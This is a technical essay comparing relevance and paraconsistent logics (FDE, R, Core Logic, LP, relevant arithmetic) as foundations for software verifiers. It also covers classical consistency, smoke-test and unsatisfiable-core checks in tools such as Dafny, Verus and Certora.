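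In the ternary-relation semantics for relevance logics, A ⇒ B is true at a point x if, for every pair of points y and z that x relates, B is true at z whenever A is true at y. Since y and z can differ, q may be true at y but not at z. Then q ⇒ q is false at x, even if p is true there, so p ⇒ (q ⇒ q) is not valid. If y and z always had to be the same, the conditional would be strict implication.

Modus ponens needs the extra condition that applying a world's conditionals to its own facts gives only what is already in that world. Logicians get different relevance logics by adding or removing conditions of this kind.

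The three-place relation doesn't block explosion by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if no world contained a contradiction, "A and not A ⇒ B" would be true everywhere for lack of a counterexample, just as with strict implication. R therefore also needs inconsistent worlds, so its protection against explosion has the same source as FDE's. To reject "A ⇒ (B or not B)", R needs worlds where neither B nor "not B" is true, much like FDE's value "neither". The three-place relation blocks paradoxes such as p ⇒ (q ⇒ q).

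### Core Logic

Neil Tennant blocks Lewis's proof without giving up any of its steps. In his Core Logic, "A" entails "A or B", and "A or B" and "not A" together entail "B". But Core Logic doesn't allow every pair of proofs to be joined into a longer one, and it rules out joining these two.

Tennant (2023), in *Core Logic as the Point of Convergence of Different Lines of Investigation*, requires every proof to be in normal form, which means that it may not build a compound statement and then take it apart again. Lewis's proof does this with "A or B", which it derives from A and then takes apart by disjunctive syllogism. Disjunctive syllogism is an argument by cases. If A is true, it contradicts "not A", and if B is true, we have B. Since Lewis got "A or B" from A, the first case applies, and it ends in a contradiction. Without the detour, the proof shows only that "A" and "not A" contradict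 each other and no longer concludes B.

Tennant (2012), in *Cut for Core Logic*, proves that this happens in general. Joining two proofs may fail to give the expected conclusion from all the premises, but there is then a proof of something at least as informative. For the classical version of his system the result is this: if a conclusion follows classically from some premises, Classical Core Logic proves either that conclusion from some of those premises, or that some of those premises contradict one another. (The basic version of Core Logic stands in the same relation to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false.)

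In the erasure example, the rules can stay as material conditionals. Disjunctive syllogism gives "the agent erases the data" from the request and the first rule, and "the agent does not erase the data" from the hold and the second rule. There is no proof that the payment is approved, so by Tennant's theorem there must be a proof that the rules and facts are contradictory, which is what someone maintaining the rules would want to know.

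Tennant requires relevance between premises and conclusion, but not between the two parts of a conditional. In his Core Logic, a proof that A is contradictory is enough to conclude "if A then B" for any B. So "if A and not A, then B" is a theorem, although it violates variable sharing. Modus ponens does not turn this theorem back into explosion, because Core Logic allows it only on a conditional that is among the proof's assumptions, not on one that has been derived.

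That restriction is hard to accept for anyone who thinks a proved theorem should be usable in later proofs. Anderson and Belnap held that any account on which entailment is not transitive is "ipso facto wrong". Tennant can reply that, by his theorem, the only conclusions lost are ones whose premises were contradictory.

The two camps disagree about whether a reasoner may discard a contradictory case. MacFarlane uses the inference "(P and not P) or R, therefore Q or R" against an earlier proposal of this kind by Timothy Smiley. Tennant's rule for arguments by cases lets a reasoner drop the contradictory case and continue with R, so the inference is valid in Core Logic. It is invalid in FDE, because P may have the value "both" while Q and R are false. Belnap's computer can't drop the contradictory case, since its sources may have reported both P and "not P".

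### Blocking explosion without relevance, and the reverse

FDE, R and Core Logic are all paraconsistent. Middelburg defines a paraconsistent logic as one in which some set of premises yields both a statement and its negation without yielding every statement. A logic can meet this definition without being a relevance logic, as Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (LP) does.

LP is FDE without the value "neither". Disjunctive syllogism and explosion still fail, because the counterexample needs only "both" and "false". But "B or not B" is always at least true in LP, so every statement entails it. For example, "the moon is made of green cheese" entails "it is raining in Ecuador or it is not", which is the kind of inference relevance logicians object to. LP has the same theorems as classical logic and differs only in what follows from premises.

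Since LP also lacks modus ponens for the material conditional, logicians have added a conditional that has it. In the version Middelburg describes, "if A then B" is true when A is false and otherwise has the same value as B. If the request and the hold are "true", the erasure is "both" and the payment's approval is "false", then each rule has the value "both". So the agent must erase and must not erase, and, as in R, the payment's approval doesn't follow. But here the request is only true, so nobody can derive that there was no request. With this conditional, "if A then B" doesn't imply "if not B then not A", and the contradiction stays confined to the erasure. That seems better than R if the only aim is to contain a contradiction, although this conditional still lets a true statement follow from anything.

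Øgaard shows that the reverse is also possible. He constructs a logic that satisfies variable sharing but where a contradiction among the premises still yields everything. One of its axioms is

((A ∧ (¬A ∨ B)) ∧ (B ⇒ B)) ⇒ B,

which has B on both sides and so obeys the rule. Since B ⇒ B is a theorem, anyone may add it to A and ¬A ∨ B, and B follows. Variable sharing restricts which conditionals are theorems, and this leaves room for explosion in reasoning from premises.

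| Logic | Does a contradiction entail everything? | Is disjunctive syllogism valid? | Is "if A and not A, then B" a theorem? | Can proofs always be chained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDE | No | No | It has no theorems | Yes |
| R | No | No | No | Yes |
| Classical Core Logic | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LP | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Øgaard's logic | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

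Whether all of these count as relevance logics depends partly on the definition. In *Variable-sharing as relevance*, Standefer proposes defining a relevance logic as one that satisfies variable sharing and is closed under modus ponens and conjunction. Core Logic does not meet this definition, but Øgaard's logic does, even though it is explosive.

### The dispute over disjunctive syllogism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rejection of disjunctive syllogism is among the most controversial features of relevance logic. Øgaard notes that Meyer, one of the field's leading figures, came to think that rejecting it was a mistake.

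For theorems alone, the loss is smaller than it sounds. Standefer notes that R proves every classical tautology built from "and", "or" and "not", and Meyer and Dunn proved in 1969 that if A and "not A or B" are both theorems of R, then so is B. But R does not allow inferring B from A and "not A or B" when these are arbitrary premises, and a verifier reasons from arbitrary premises all the time.

Critics doubt that people ordinarily use the strong "or". Suppose a clerk asks a payment system whether a refund went out on either Monday or Tuesday. The system has a record for Monday and answers yes. The clerk then learns that no refund went out on Tuesday and concludes that it went out on Monday. The system's answer used the weak "or", because it rested on Monday's record alone. The clerk's reasoning still seems good. Burgess challenged Anderson and Belnap's account of ordinary reasoning in *Relevance*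 (1981), and Stephen Read and Chris Mortensen continued the argument in replies up to 1986.

A defender can reply that the clerk was right only because the records were consistent. If the system had one record of a refund on Tuesday, another denying it, and none for Monday, it would still answer yes to the first question and confirm that no refund went out on Tuesday. The clerk would again conclude that the refund went out on Monday, this time wrongly.

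MacFarlane presents a more abstract argument for disjunctive syllogism. Its premises are that if "A or B" and "not A" are both true, then B is true, and that a statement and the claim that it is true can each be inferred from the other. Given "A or B" and "not A", both are true, so B is true, and therefore B. The argument uses only modus ponens, which relevance logicians accept, so they have difficulty saying that disjunctive syllogism preserves truth but is invalid for lack of relevance.

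One way to block explosion is to deny that disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, preserves truth. Priest does this by holding that some statements, such as "this statement is false", are both true and false. If A is one of them and B is only false, then "A or B" and "not A" are true but B is not. David Lewis replied: "No truth does have, and no truth could have, a true negation." He admitted that this was dogmatic and that he had no undisputed ground from which to defend it.

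Belnap's "both" means that the computer has received both reports, whatever the facts are, so his answer doesn't require any contradiction to be true. From "A or B" and "not A", the computer may conclude that either B is at least true or, as he puts it, "something funny is going on" with A. This is a sensible policy for a database that may contain mistakes. Belnap conceded that the computer would do better to give up one of the conflicting reports, but he knew of no practical way to automate this.

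David Lewis thought people handle inconsistent beliefs differently. He had once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never drew absurd conclusions because he never used all three beliefs together. He proposed dividing an inconsistent body of beliefs into consistent fragments and using full classical logic, including disjunctive syllogism, inside each. Deciding where to divide them is difficult. If the company with the account agent put the privacy team's rules in one fragment and the legal team's in another, each fragment would be consistent, but nobody could draw a conclusion that needed a rule from each team.

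Adding the premise ¬(A ∧ ¬A), to say that A is not contradictory, doesn't restore disjunctive syllogism for A in FDE. If A is "both", then so is ¬(A ∧ ¬A), so the premise is at least true in the case it was meant to exclude. Middelburg notes that a richer language, LP with the added conditional and a constant F that is always false, can state that A is consistent as "if A then F, or if not A then F". This is false when A is "both" and true otherwise. With that premise, disjunctive syllogism is valid for A again, but so is explosion, since A, "not A" and "A is consistent" can't all be at least true. Somebody who adds the premise without checking it therefore has no more protection against a contradiction in A than classical logic gives.

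## What a verifier based on relevance logic would and would not stop

Since relevance logics block explosion, it is tempting to build a verifier on one. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. A verifier passes outputs trivially because explosion lets it prove anything from contradictory assumptions.
2. In a relevance logic, a contradiction does not entail everything.
3. So a verifier that reasons in a relevance logic has no trivial passes.

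The first premise is true of only some trivial passes. The second is true of FDE, R and Core Logic, but it is much less reassuring once the verifier reasons about numbers. Even where both premises hold, the conclusion is too strong, because a verifier can still prove the wrong thing from a contradiction, even if it can't prove everything.

### Conflicting rules and unrelated outputs

The argument works best for rules about actions. When a customer has both an erasure request and a legal hold, a classical verifier proves that an unrelated payment is approved, but a verifier that uses FDE or R does not.

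*A Paraconsistent Higher Order Logic* (Villadsen, 2002) gives a medical example with two patients. One clinician says that symptoms 1 and 3 together imply disease 2, and that diseases 1 and 2 exclude each other. Another says that symptoms 1 and 4 together imply disease 1, and that symptom 3 without symptom 1 implies disease 2. A pathologist reports that John has symptoms 1, 3 and 4 and that Mary has only symptom 3. By these rules, John has both diseases even though they exclude each other, and Mary has disease 2. In classical logic, the contradiction about John also proves that Mary both has and doesn't have each disease, but in Villadsen's logic it doesn't affect her diagnosis.

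Keeping the two patients in separate databases would protect Mary, but as Villadsen points out, classical logic would still conclude that John has some third disease that nobody has mentioned. (His logic is paraconsistent but not a relevance logic, because it accepts some irrelevant conditionals.)

### Outputs inside the conflict

John's own diagnosis is still contradictory, and a verifier has to handle such cases. Dana's case is similar. She is on both the staff list and the contractor list, so one rule allows her to export files and another forbids it. In R, the rules and facts prove both that she may export a file and that she may not. A verifier that checks only whether the export is allowed will approve it.

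Belnap's four-valued logic has the same feature, because its conclusions only have to be at least true. A verifier can avoid the mistake by checking the answers to both questions. The table compares three policies using R and adds Lee, who is only on the staff list.

| Action | Provably allowed? | Provably forbidden? | Approve if allowed | Approve unless forbidden | Approve if allowed and not forbidden |
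|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee exports a file | Yes | No | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Dana exports a file | Yes | Yes | Approve | Block | Block |
| Dana deletes a backup, which no rule mentions | No | No | Block | Approve | Block |

A verifier based on R would not catch everything, although the last column looks right. Suppose the account agent has a third rule that it may email the customer special offers if there is no erasure request. R allows contraposition, so for a customer with both a request and a hold, it proves that there was no request. The third rule then proves that the agent may send the offers. No rule forbids them, so the verifier reports "allowed and not forbidden", even though the customer has asked the company to erase everything it holds about them. R does not block this proof because every step is relevant. LP with the added conditional would not make this mistake,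 because that conditional does not contrapose.

### Trivial passes that need no explosion

Many trivial passes don't involve a contradiction. A server that never receives a request satisfies "there is no request, or the server eventually grants it" because the first part is true. This requires only the step from "A" to "A or B", which is valid in both FDE and R. A neural network whose input region is empty passes by the same step, because every altitude is outside the region, so it is either outside the region or gets a safe rate of descent. A program with no postcondition passes in any logic, because the verifier has nothing to prove.

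If an engineer instead wrote requirements with the relevant conditional, the verifier would have to derive the grant from the request. It would reject a server that never receives requests, and also one that grants constantly without reading them. This would be an improvement because the logic itself would serve as a vacuity check.

But a verifier that required the grant to follow relevantly from the request would also fail servers that grant constantly by design, which an engineer may be happy with. It would also have to be a different kind of tool from a model checker, because a model checker explores the states that a system can reach, and "the grant follows relevantly from the request" is not a claim about those states. A classical vacuity check gives the engineer much of the same information and lets them decide whether the pass is a problem.

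### How contradictions spread through arithmetic

Specifications are full of numbers, so a verifier needs arithmetic as well as logic. The best-studied relevant arithmetic is R♯, which has the usual Peano axioms for whole numbers but uses R in place of classical logic. The main text on R♯ is *Arithmetic Formulated Relevantly* (Meyer, 2021), a monograph from the 1970s published after Meyer's death.

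Meyer wanted an arithmetic in which one false equation need not imply all the others. He argues that if 0 equaled 2, it would be gratuitous to conclude that 0 also equals 1. In arithmetic modulo 2, where counting goes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and 2 are the same but 0 and 1 are not. *A Fresh Look at Relevant Number Theory* (Slaney, 2024) states that in Meyer's arithmetic, R♯, for any particular numbers, a = b implies c = d if and only if the difference between a and b divides the difference between c and d. So 0 = 20 implies 5 = 25 but not 5 = 6.

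The spread comes from the R♯ theorem x = y ⇒ xz = yz, which lets one multiply both sides of an equation by the same number. Multiplying 0 = 1 by n gives 0 = n, and 0 = 1 implies every other equation too, because 1 divides every difference.

Safety requirements are more often limits than equations, and limits fare much worse. Meyer defines "t is less than u" to mean that t + X + 1 = u for some whole number X. Now suppose one price list puts a fare at 50 dollars and another puts the same fare at 30. The verifier can reason as follows about a refund that has nothing to do with that fare:

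1. 50 = 30, since both equal the fare, so 20 = 0.
2. 1,000,020 = 0. (multiply both sides by 50,001)
3. The refund plus 1,000,020 equals the refund. (add the refund to both sides)
4. The refund is more than 1,000,000. (by the definition, with X equal to the refund plus 19)

R♯ accepts every step. A larger multiplier gives any higher limit, and multiplying by "the refund plus 1" in step 2 proves that the refund is *below* any given number. Contradictory bounds have the same effect. If the fare is above 50 and below 30, then 0 equals some number of at least 22, and the argument continues as before.

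A contradiction can prove unrelated negated statements by another route. Meyer notes in *Kurt Gödel and the Consistency of R##* that every contradiction in the language of arithmetic implies 0 ≠ 0. Every equation implies 0 = 0, because both sides can be multiplied by 0, so by contraposition 0 ≠ 0 implies the negation of every equation. Even "the fare is 50" and "the fare is not 50" therefore together prove that the refund is not 40 dollars. They also prove that the refund is not above 100 dollars, because "not above 100" amounts to denying a series of equations.

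| Assumptions about the fare | Prove 0 = 1? | Prove the refund is above 1,000,000? | Prove the refund is not above 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 50, and it is not 50 | No | No | Yes |
| It is 50, and it is 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is above 50, and it is below 30 | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is 50, and it is 49 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Meyer writes that relevance "bounds the harm that even potential contradictions can do". That is true for equations. In the first three rows, the verifier still can't prove that the refund is exactly 40 dollars. But if two bounds on the fare were swapped, a verifier using R♯ would approve almost any limit on the refund, and swapped bounds are a much more likely mistake than a fare that is both 50 and not 50. A contradiction about erasing data doesn't affect the arithmetic unless some rule connects the two.

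Weakening the logic by dropping contraction, the principle that a premise used twice need only be stated once, would help stop the spread only if the verifier limited how often it could use each assumption. The multiplication theorem depends on contraction. Slaney reports that without it, a = b implies c = d only if the two differences are equal, so 0 = 20 no longer implies 0 = 40. But that restriction applies only when each use of the premise is counted, and a verifier keeps its assumptions available throughout. It can infer 20 = 40 from 0 = 20, then use 0 = 20 again to get 0 = 40.

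Fractions make the problem worse. Sensor readings and neural network inputs are rarely whole numbers, and Slaney shows that if R♯ is extended to fractions, either ordinary reasoning about equations fails, or a/b = c/d stops being equivalent to ad = bc, or the theory proves new things about whole numbers. He favours accepting the last and adds an axiom under which any false equation makes all numbers equal, because if 0 = 20, for example, dividing both sides by 20 gives 0 = 1.

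### Running first-degree entailment on a classical solver

A verifier based on relevance logic would also lose much of its machinery. A SAT solver, the core of most SMT solvers, works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". When all but one of the alternatives in a clause are false, the solver concludes that the last is true. This step, called unit propagation, is a form of disjunctive syllogism, and it takes up much of a solver's running time.

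Proof by refutation also fails in FDE, because every basic statement can have the value "both", so any set of formulas can be at least true together. A solver that added the negated goal to the assumptions would therefore never return "unsat". It has to search instead for an assignment in which the assumptions are at least true and the goal is *not* at least true. *On the relationship between fuzzy logic and four-valued relevance logic* gives a procedure for this that differs from a classical one only in how it treats negation.

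A verifier can still use an existing classical solver by giving it two ordinary true-or-false statements for each basic statement p: p⁺ for "p is at least true" and p⁻ for "p is at least false". *Constraint Propagation for First-Order Logic and Inductive Definitions (2010)* describes this kind of encoding as standard. T(A) denotes the translation of "A is at least true", and F(A) denotes the translation of "A is at least false".

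| Statement | T | F |
|---|---|---|
| p | p⁺ | p⁻ |
| ¬A | F(A) | T(A) |
| A ∧ B | T(A) ∧ T(B) | F(A) ∨ F(B) |
| A ∨ B | T(A) ∨ T(B) | F(A) ∧ F(B) |

The assumptions entail the goal in FDE exactly when the translated assumptions, together with ¬T(goal), are classically unsatisfiable. The translation doubles the number of basic statements but keeps the formulas about the same length.

Take the customer with a request (q) and a hold (h), and let e be "the agent erases the data" and p "this payment is approved". The rules are ¬q ∨ e and ¬h ∨ ¬e. To ask whether the payment's approval follows, the verifier sends the solver

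q⁺, h⁺, q⁻ ∨ e⁺, h⁻ ∨ e⁻, ¬p⁺

and the solver returns "sat", because every statement except p⁺ can be true. So the payment's approval doesn't follow. But if the last item is ¬e⁺, the solver also returns "sat", with q⁻ true, so the verifier can't prove that the agent should erase anything. This is the loss of disjunctive syllogism again, in a form an engineer can repair.

The repair is to add ¬(q⁺ ∧ q⁻) and ¬(h⁺ ∧ h⁻), which state that the facts of the case are not contradictory. Since q⁺ is true, q⁻ must now be false, and the first rule gives e⁺. The second rule gives e⁻ in the same way. The verifier then reports that the agent both must and must not erase the data, and still doesn't approve the payment. Villadsen similarly requires the pathologist's observations, but not the diagnoses, to be consistent. As with the consistency premise in LP, explosion returns if the facts contradict each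 other, so the added constraints are safe only for facts that something else has checked.

The translation doesn't help with numbers. If "the fare is above 50" and "the fare is below 30" each become a pair of independent true-or-false statements, the translation loses the fact that both are about the same fare, and the solver can't calculate with them. If they keep their ordinary meaning, they contradict each other and the solver returns "unsat" for every goal.

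### The difficulty of deciding R

FDE has no conditional. The obvious remedy is to use R, which has one, but R is far harder to automate. In *The undecidability of entailment and relevant implication*, Urquhart (1984) proved that no program can decide for every formula whether it is a theorem of R, even though R's formulas contain only basic statements and connectives. In classical logic, a truth table can settle the question for any such formula, though the table may be very long. Urquhart's *Four Variables Suffice* corrects a faulty proof in the earlier paper and shows that R is undecidable even for formulas built from only four basic statements.

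For decades, Urquhart's argument, which uses a theorem from lattice theory, was the only known proof that these logics are undecidable. Knudstorp (2026), in *Undecidability in Relevant Logic*, gives a second proof, which uses square tiles with coloured edges. No program can decide, for every finite set of such tiles, whether copies of them can cover the plane with matching colours on adjacent edges. Knudstorp translates each set of tiles into a formula that is unprovable in R exactly when the tiles can cover the plane, so a program that decided R would also solve the tiling problem. The formula doesn't contain negation, so R is undecidable even without it. Many weaker relatives of R are also undecidable.

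Restricting R further makes it decidable, but deciding it is still hardly practical. With the conditional as the only connective, the problem is complete for doubly exponential time, according to *Implicational Relevance Logic is 2-EXPTIME-Complete (2014)*. Adding "and" makes the worst-case running time grow like the Ackermann function, which is faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, according to *Complexity Hierarchies Beyond Elementary (2013)*.

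Undecidability alone wouldn't rule out a verifier based on R. Tools like Dafny already work on undecidable problems, though they sometimes run out of time or return "unknown". But they can use fast classical reasoning for the parts of a problem that involve only connectives, and in R even those parts are undecidable. RM3 is an alternative because truth tables can decide those parts. But it has some irrelevant theorems that R doesn't, such as "A, or A ⇒ B", which Middelburg lists among RM3's axioms.

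### Theorems that relevant arithmetic misses

Meyer hoped that R♯ would prove every theorem of classical Peano arithmetic that it can express without ⇒. This required that whenever both premises of a disjunctive syllogism are theorems of R♯, the conclusion is too. Meyer and Dunn had proved this property for R, but *Whither relevant arithmetic?* (Friedman and Meyer, 1992) showed that it fails for R♯.

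They did so by finding a classical theorem that R♯ can't prove. Ferguson and Priest (2021), in *Meyer's Relevant Arithmetic*, write it out:

∀x ∃y ∀z ∃a ∃b (a(2x + 1) + b(y − z²) = 1)

In words, for every odd number there is a y such that y minus a square never shares a factor with that odd number. This is true of the whole numbers but false of the complex numbers, where 2x + 1 can be 0 and every y is a square, so the left side can be made 0 whatever a and b are. Friedman and Meyer show that any theorem of R♯ without negation or ⇒ must also hold in the complex numbers, so this statement can't be one of them.

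A refund program will never need this theorem, so losing it matters much less in practice than losing disjunctive syllogism for ordinary assumptions. Friedman and Meyer say that R♯ proves the best-known theorems of arithmetic without difficulty. One available repair is to add a rule with infinitely many premises, which no computer can apply in general. The other is to add the axiom Slaney uses for fractions. He proves that it restores every classical theorem, but it also lets any false equation prove all the others. So the relevant arithmetic that recovers classical mathematics in a form a computer could use is also the one that does the least to stop contradictions from spreading.

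### Systems built to tolerate contradictions

Belnap proposed how a question-answering computer should reason. Weber and Bell (1994), in *A Note on Paraconsistent Entailment in Machine Learning*, trace several logics then used to represent knowledge in machine learning systems back to his proposal. Software engineers have since developed methods closer to verification, though few of these methods use relevance logic.

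Anthony Hunter and Bashar Nuseibeh applied quasi-classical logic to software requirements in the late 1990s. A proof in this logic may take compound statements apart, including by disjunctive syllogism, and then build new ones, but it may not take apart the ones it has built. Lewis's proof builds a disjunction and then applies disjunctive syllogism to it, so it fails much as it does in Core Logic. Hunter and Nuseibeh also labelled each statement, which lets an engineer trace a contradiction to the requirements behind it.

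Steve Easterbrook and Marsha Chechik built a model checker for systems that several people have described differently. It merges their descriptions into one model, in which a statement can be true according to one person and false according to another. It evaluates each property in the same way, so an engineer can see which properties hold regardless of the disagreement.

Norihiro Kamide and Heinrich Wansing developed temporal logics with a negation that doesn't explode. Doubling the basic statements, much as with FDE, translates these logics into ordinary temporal logic, so existing model checkers can handle them.

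In Jingde Cheng's work on security protocols, a program uses relevance logic to derive consequences from a description of the protocol and its attackers, and an analyst looks among them for signs of an attack. Unlike a verifier, this method doesn't check a property stated in advance. Relevance logic keeps the program from producing endless conditionals whose two halves have nothing to do with each other.

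The most ambitious proposal is Direct Logic, which Hewitt (2008) offers as a replacement for classical logic throughout computer science in *Formalizing common sense reasoning for scalable inconsistency-robust information integration using Direct Logic*. It keeps disjunctive syllogism but restricts other inference steps, including general proof by contradiction. When a question has conflicting answers, a system can report both, joined by the word "but".

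Hewitt's main example formalizes *Catch-22*, Joseph Heller's novel about an airman, Yossarian, who would be excused from flying if he were crazy but counts as sane if he wants to be excused. The rules prove both that Yossarian flies and that he doesn't. Hewitt adds that the moon is not obliged to fly and notes that classical logic then proves that the moon flies an aircraft. He presents this as a danger of reasoning from inconsistent information and says that Direct Logic avoids it.

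But the moon's flight doesn't depend on the contradiction about Yossarian:

1. The moon is not obliged to fly. (assumption)
2. Anyone sane is obliged to fly, so the moon is not sane.
3. Anyone who is neither obliged to fly nor flies is sane, so the moon is obliged to fly or it flies.
4. So the moon flies. (from 1 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism)

These assumptions about the moon are consistent. The rules about "anyone" cause the problem because they also cover the moon, which is an ordinary mistake in a specification. The proof uses only contraposition, a De Morgan law and disjunctive syllogism. Hewitt lists all three among the inferences that Direct Logic allows, so Direct Logic also appears to prove that the moon flies. R would block step 4, but only because it rejects disjunctive syllogism everywhere, including in sound arguments.

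These methods were designed for requirements, models, protocols and knowledge bases written by people. None of the work described here tested them on a learned policy or on specifications written by a language model. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2021) proposes four truth values as a foundation for AI, but to represent an AI system's own evidence rather than to verify what the system does. Goertzel also remarks that paraconsistent logic has "not played a huge role" in logic-based AI so far.

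### Tolerating contradictions or repairing them

Hewitt argues for tolerating contradictions on the grounds that large software systems always contain them. Different groups maintain the code, the documentation and the descriptions of how people use the system, and when they settle one conflict they usually create others. Villadsen agrees that removing a contradiction would be better, but doubts that anyone can keep hundreds or thousands of changing rules consistent. It may also be unclear which rule to change.

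Hewitt quotes advice from Russo, Nuseibeh and Easterbrook (2000) on what developers can do when they find a contradiction and can't resolve it at once. They can ignore it if the risk is low, defer it while they gather information, make an exception to the consistency rule it breaks, or improve the description without resolving every conflict. If they defer it, they should flag the affected parts. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that the developers have already found the contradiction. A verifier that stops a contradiction from spreading without reporting it gives them no reason to flag anything.

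Tolerating contradictions also suits some tasks better than others. Hewitt cites the logician J. Michael Dunn's observation that people searching the web are often better off finding contradictory information than none, because they can then compare the sources. But a verifier that controls an agent's actions has to approve or block each one, often before anyone has looked at it, and a wrongly approved action may delete records that a court needs.

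For such a verifier, the case for repairing contradictions first is stronger, at least when they affect the action in question. Relevance logic offers a way to keep the system running in the meantime. If a classical verifier detects that the facts about Dana contradict the rules and stops, it can't approve any of her actions, even those on which the rules are clear, until somebody corrects the lists. A contradiction-tolerant verifier could keep approving those and refer her file exports to a person. That would be useful for a company with thousands of rules, provided that the conflict doesn't involve numbers and the verifier uses a conditional that doesn't contrapose.

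## Consistency and proof-use checks within classical logic

A classical verifier approves outputs from contradictory assumptions because it treats every "unsat" as an approval. Changing the logic is one way to prevent this, but the verifier can also keep classical logic and add one of three checks. It can search for a situation that makes all the assumptions true, which would prove them consistent. It can try to prove "false" from the assumptions and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Or it can inspect a finished proof and raise an alarm if the proof never used the goal. Failing to prove "false" establishes less than finding a satisfying situation, and finding that one proof used the goal establishes less still. But the weaker checks work on many problems where the solver can't produce a satisfying situation.

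### Finding a situation that satisfies the assumptions

The verifier sends the solver only the assumptions, without the negated goal. If the solver returns "sat" with an assignment of values, anyone can confirm the result by substituting those values into the assumptions. Sequent-Prover requires this check before it counts a claim as entailed.

Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a version for smart contracts, in which the tool ignores the rule's assertions and checks whether any run reaches the end of the rule. According to *Rule Sanity Checks (Solana)*, the tool for the Solana blockchain deletes every assertion and then searches for such a run.

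Looking for a complete run matters because the contradiction may not be in the written requirements. One of Certora's examples goes like this:

1. The rule requires that a recipient's balance is zero and that an amount is positive.
2. It calls the contract's deposit function and then its transfer function. Both calls use the same record of who is calling and how much currency the call carries.
3. It asserts that the recipient's balance is now positive.

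The contract cancels any deposit that carries no currency. It also cancels any transfer that carries currency, because the transfer function can't receive it. Since the two calls share one record, the contract always cancels one of them and no run reaches the assertion. The two requirements in step 1 are consistent, so checking them alone would not detect this conflict.

Certora's tool runs this check only if the user asks for it. A more advanced mode also looks for redundant parts of assertions. For example, if x can't be negative, it reports that the "then" part of "if x is below 5, then x is at least 0" is always true. Certora recommends starting with the basic mode because the advanced one also flags some correct rules. Hardware engineers similarly found that not every vacuous pass was a mistake.

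The account agent's rules about erasure requests and legal holds pass this check because they conflict only for customers with both. To find such a conflict in advance, an engineer has to add "there is a request and a hold" to the rules and run the check again. With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs of "if" parts to try, which is feasible. But three rules can conflict even when no two of them do, and trying every combination of 100 rules is infeasible.

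The alternative is to run the check on each case as it arrives, with the facts included. For a customer with both a request and a hold, the solver returns "unsat" from the rules and facts alone, so no proof about this customer can be trusted. This takes one extra query per action and catches every conflict that affects the case, but only after the system has gone live.

### Trying to prove "false"

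Solvers often can't produce a satisfying situation for a program. The verifier supplies general axioms about every possible list or memory state, and the solver would have to check infinitely many instances of these axioms to confirm a situation. It usually returns "unknown" instead.

Smoke testing is a less demanding check. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) describes it as adding the statement "assert false" at relevant points in the program. If the verifier can prove one of these assertions, either the assumptions at that point contradict each other or no run ever reaches it. Several established tools offer smoke testing, including Boogie (the verifier that Dafny uses internally), Why3 and Frama-C.

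The negation of "false" is "true", which adds nothing to the formula, so the solver again receives the assumptions alone. The two checks differ only in how they handle the case where the solver stops without an answer.

| Solver's response to the assumptions alone | Search for a satisfying situation | Smoke test |
|---|---|---|
| "sat" | Consistent | No alarm |
| "unsat" | Contradictory | Alarm |
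| "unknown" | Not shown to be consistent | No alarm |

A smoke test can therefore miss a contradiction that affects a real proof. Tomb and Joshi explain that a solver may apply a general axiom only when an expression of a certain shape appears in the query. The smoke test's goal, "false", contains no such expressions. Two contradictory axioms about sorted lists could go unused during the smoke test but let the verifier prove any goal that mentions a sorted list.

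### Asking whether the proof used the goal

When a solver returns "unsat" for a query made up of the assumptions and the negated goal, it can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of those formulas that is already contradictory. If the core doesn't include the negated goal, the assumptions are contradictory and the proof is vacuous.

A proposal for the code verifier Verus works through an example in which a function assumes that x is above 10 and below 5, and promises that x is 42. Verus first verifies the function as usual, and it passes. The check then builds a second query with a tracking variable for each part. A tracking variable is a true-or-false switch that turns one formula on. Write v₁ and v₂ for the switches on the assumptions and a for the switch on the goal:

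- v₁ → x > 10
- v₂ → x < 5
- ¬(a ∧ x = 42)
- v₁, v₂ and a are all true.

The solver returns "unsat" with the core v₁, v₂, which does not include a. If nothing forces a to be true, the solver can set it to false, which makes the third formula true for every x and removes the goal from the query. The first two formulas still contradict each other, so Verus would report that the proof is vacuous.

Now suppose the assumptions are that x is a whole number above 41 and below 43. Without a, the solver can satisfy everything else by setting x to 42. Any contradiction therefore depends on a, so a is in the core and the check gives no warning.

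The goal has to use "and" where the assumptions use "if". The negation of "if a, then x is 42" is "a is true and x is not 42", which keeps the denied goal in force whether or not the solver uses the switch. The core would then never need a, and every proof would look vacuous. (The proposal says instead that a would always be in the core, which appears to be a slip. The encoding it recommends is the right one either way.)

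In the proposal's last example, which resembles an agent's tool contract, Verus assumes a function's postcondition without checking the function's body. The postcondition requires the result to be both above and below the input, so a caller can prove "false". The core contains the postcondition but not the goal, so the programmer can also see which contract to fix.

The proposed Verus check would be optional and would require a second query per function. As of 26 May 2026, the proposal was still an open pull request awaiting the maintainers' approval. Dafny has had the same check since version 4.4, as an option that is off by default. When turned on, the check flags the false assertion about the Find routine.

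The core shows more than whether the goal played a part. Tomb and Joshi interpret what is missing from it as follows:

| Missing from the core | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | The proof is vacuous | "x is 42" above |
| An assumption | The proof doesn't need it | A binary search requires a sorted list, but Dafny checks only that it never reads outside the list |
| A statement in the program | No requirement depends on it, or no run reaches it | The same search could return any number |

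The last row is relevant to the generated programs that Vempaty and colleagues examined, most of which had no postcondition. Without one, Dafny can report that no proof uses the statements that compute the answer. It reports this in a log rather than as a warning because programmers often leave parts of a program unspecified on purpose.

### Proving the goal or refuting the premises

The core check tests whether the solver proved the goal or refuted the premises, which are the two outcomes in Tennant's theorem.

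A core is minimal if removing any formula from it leaves a consistent set. If a minimal core contains the negated goal, the premises in it are consistent and entail the goal. If it doesn't, the solver has shown that the premises are inconsistent. So a classical verifier can make Tennant's distinction without changing its logic or its solver.

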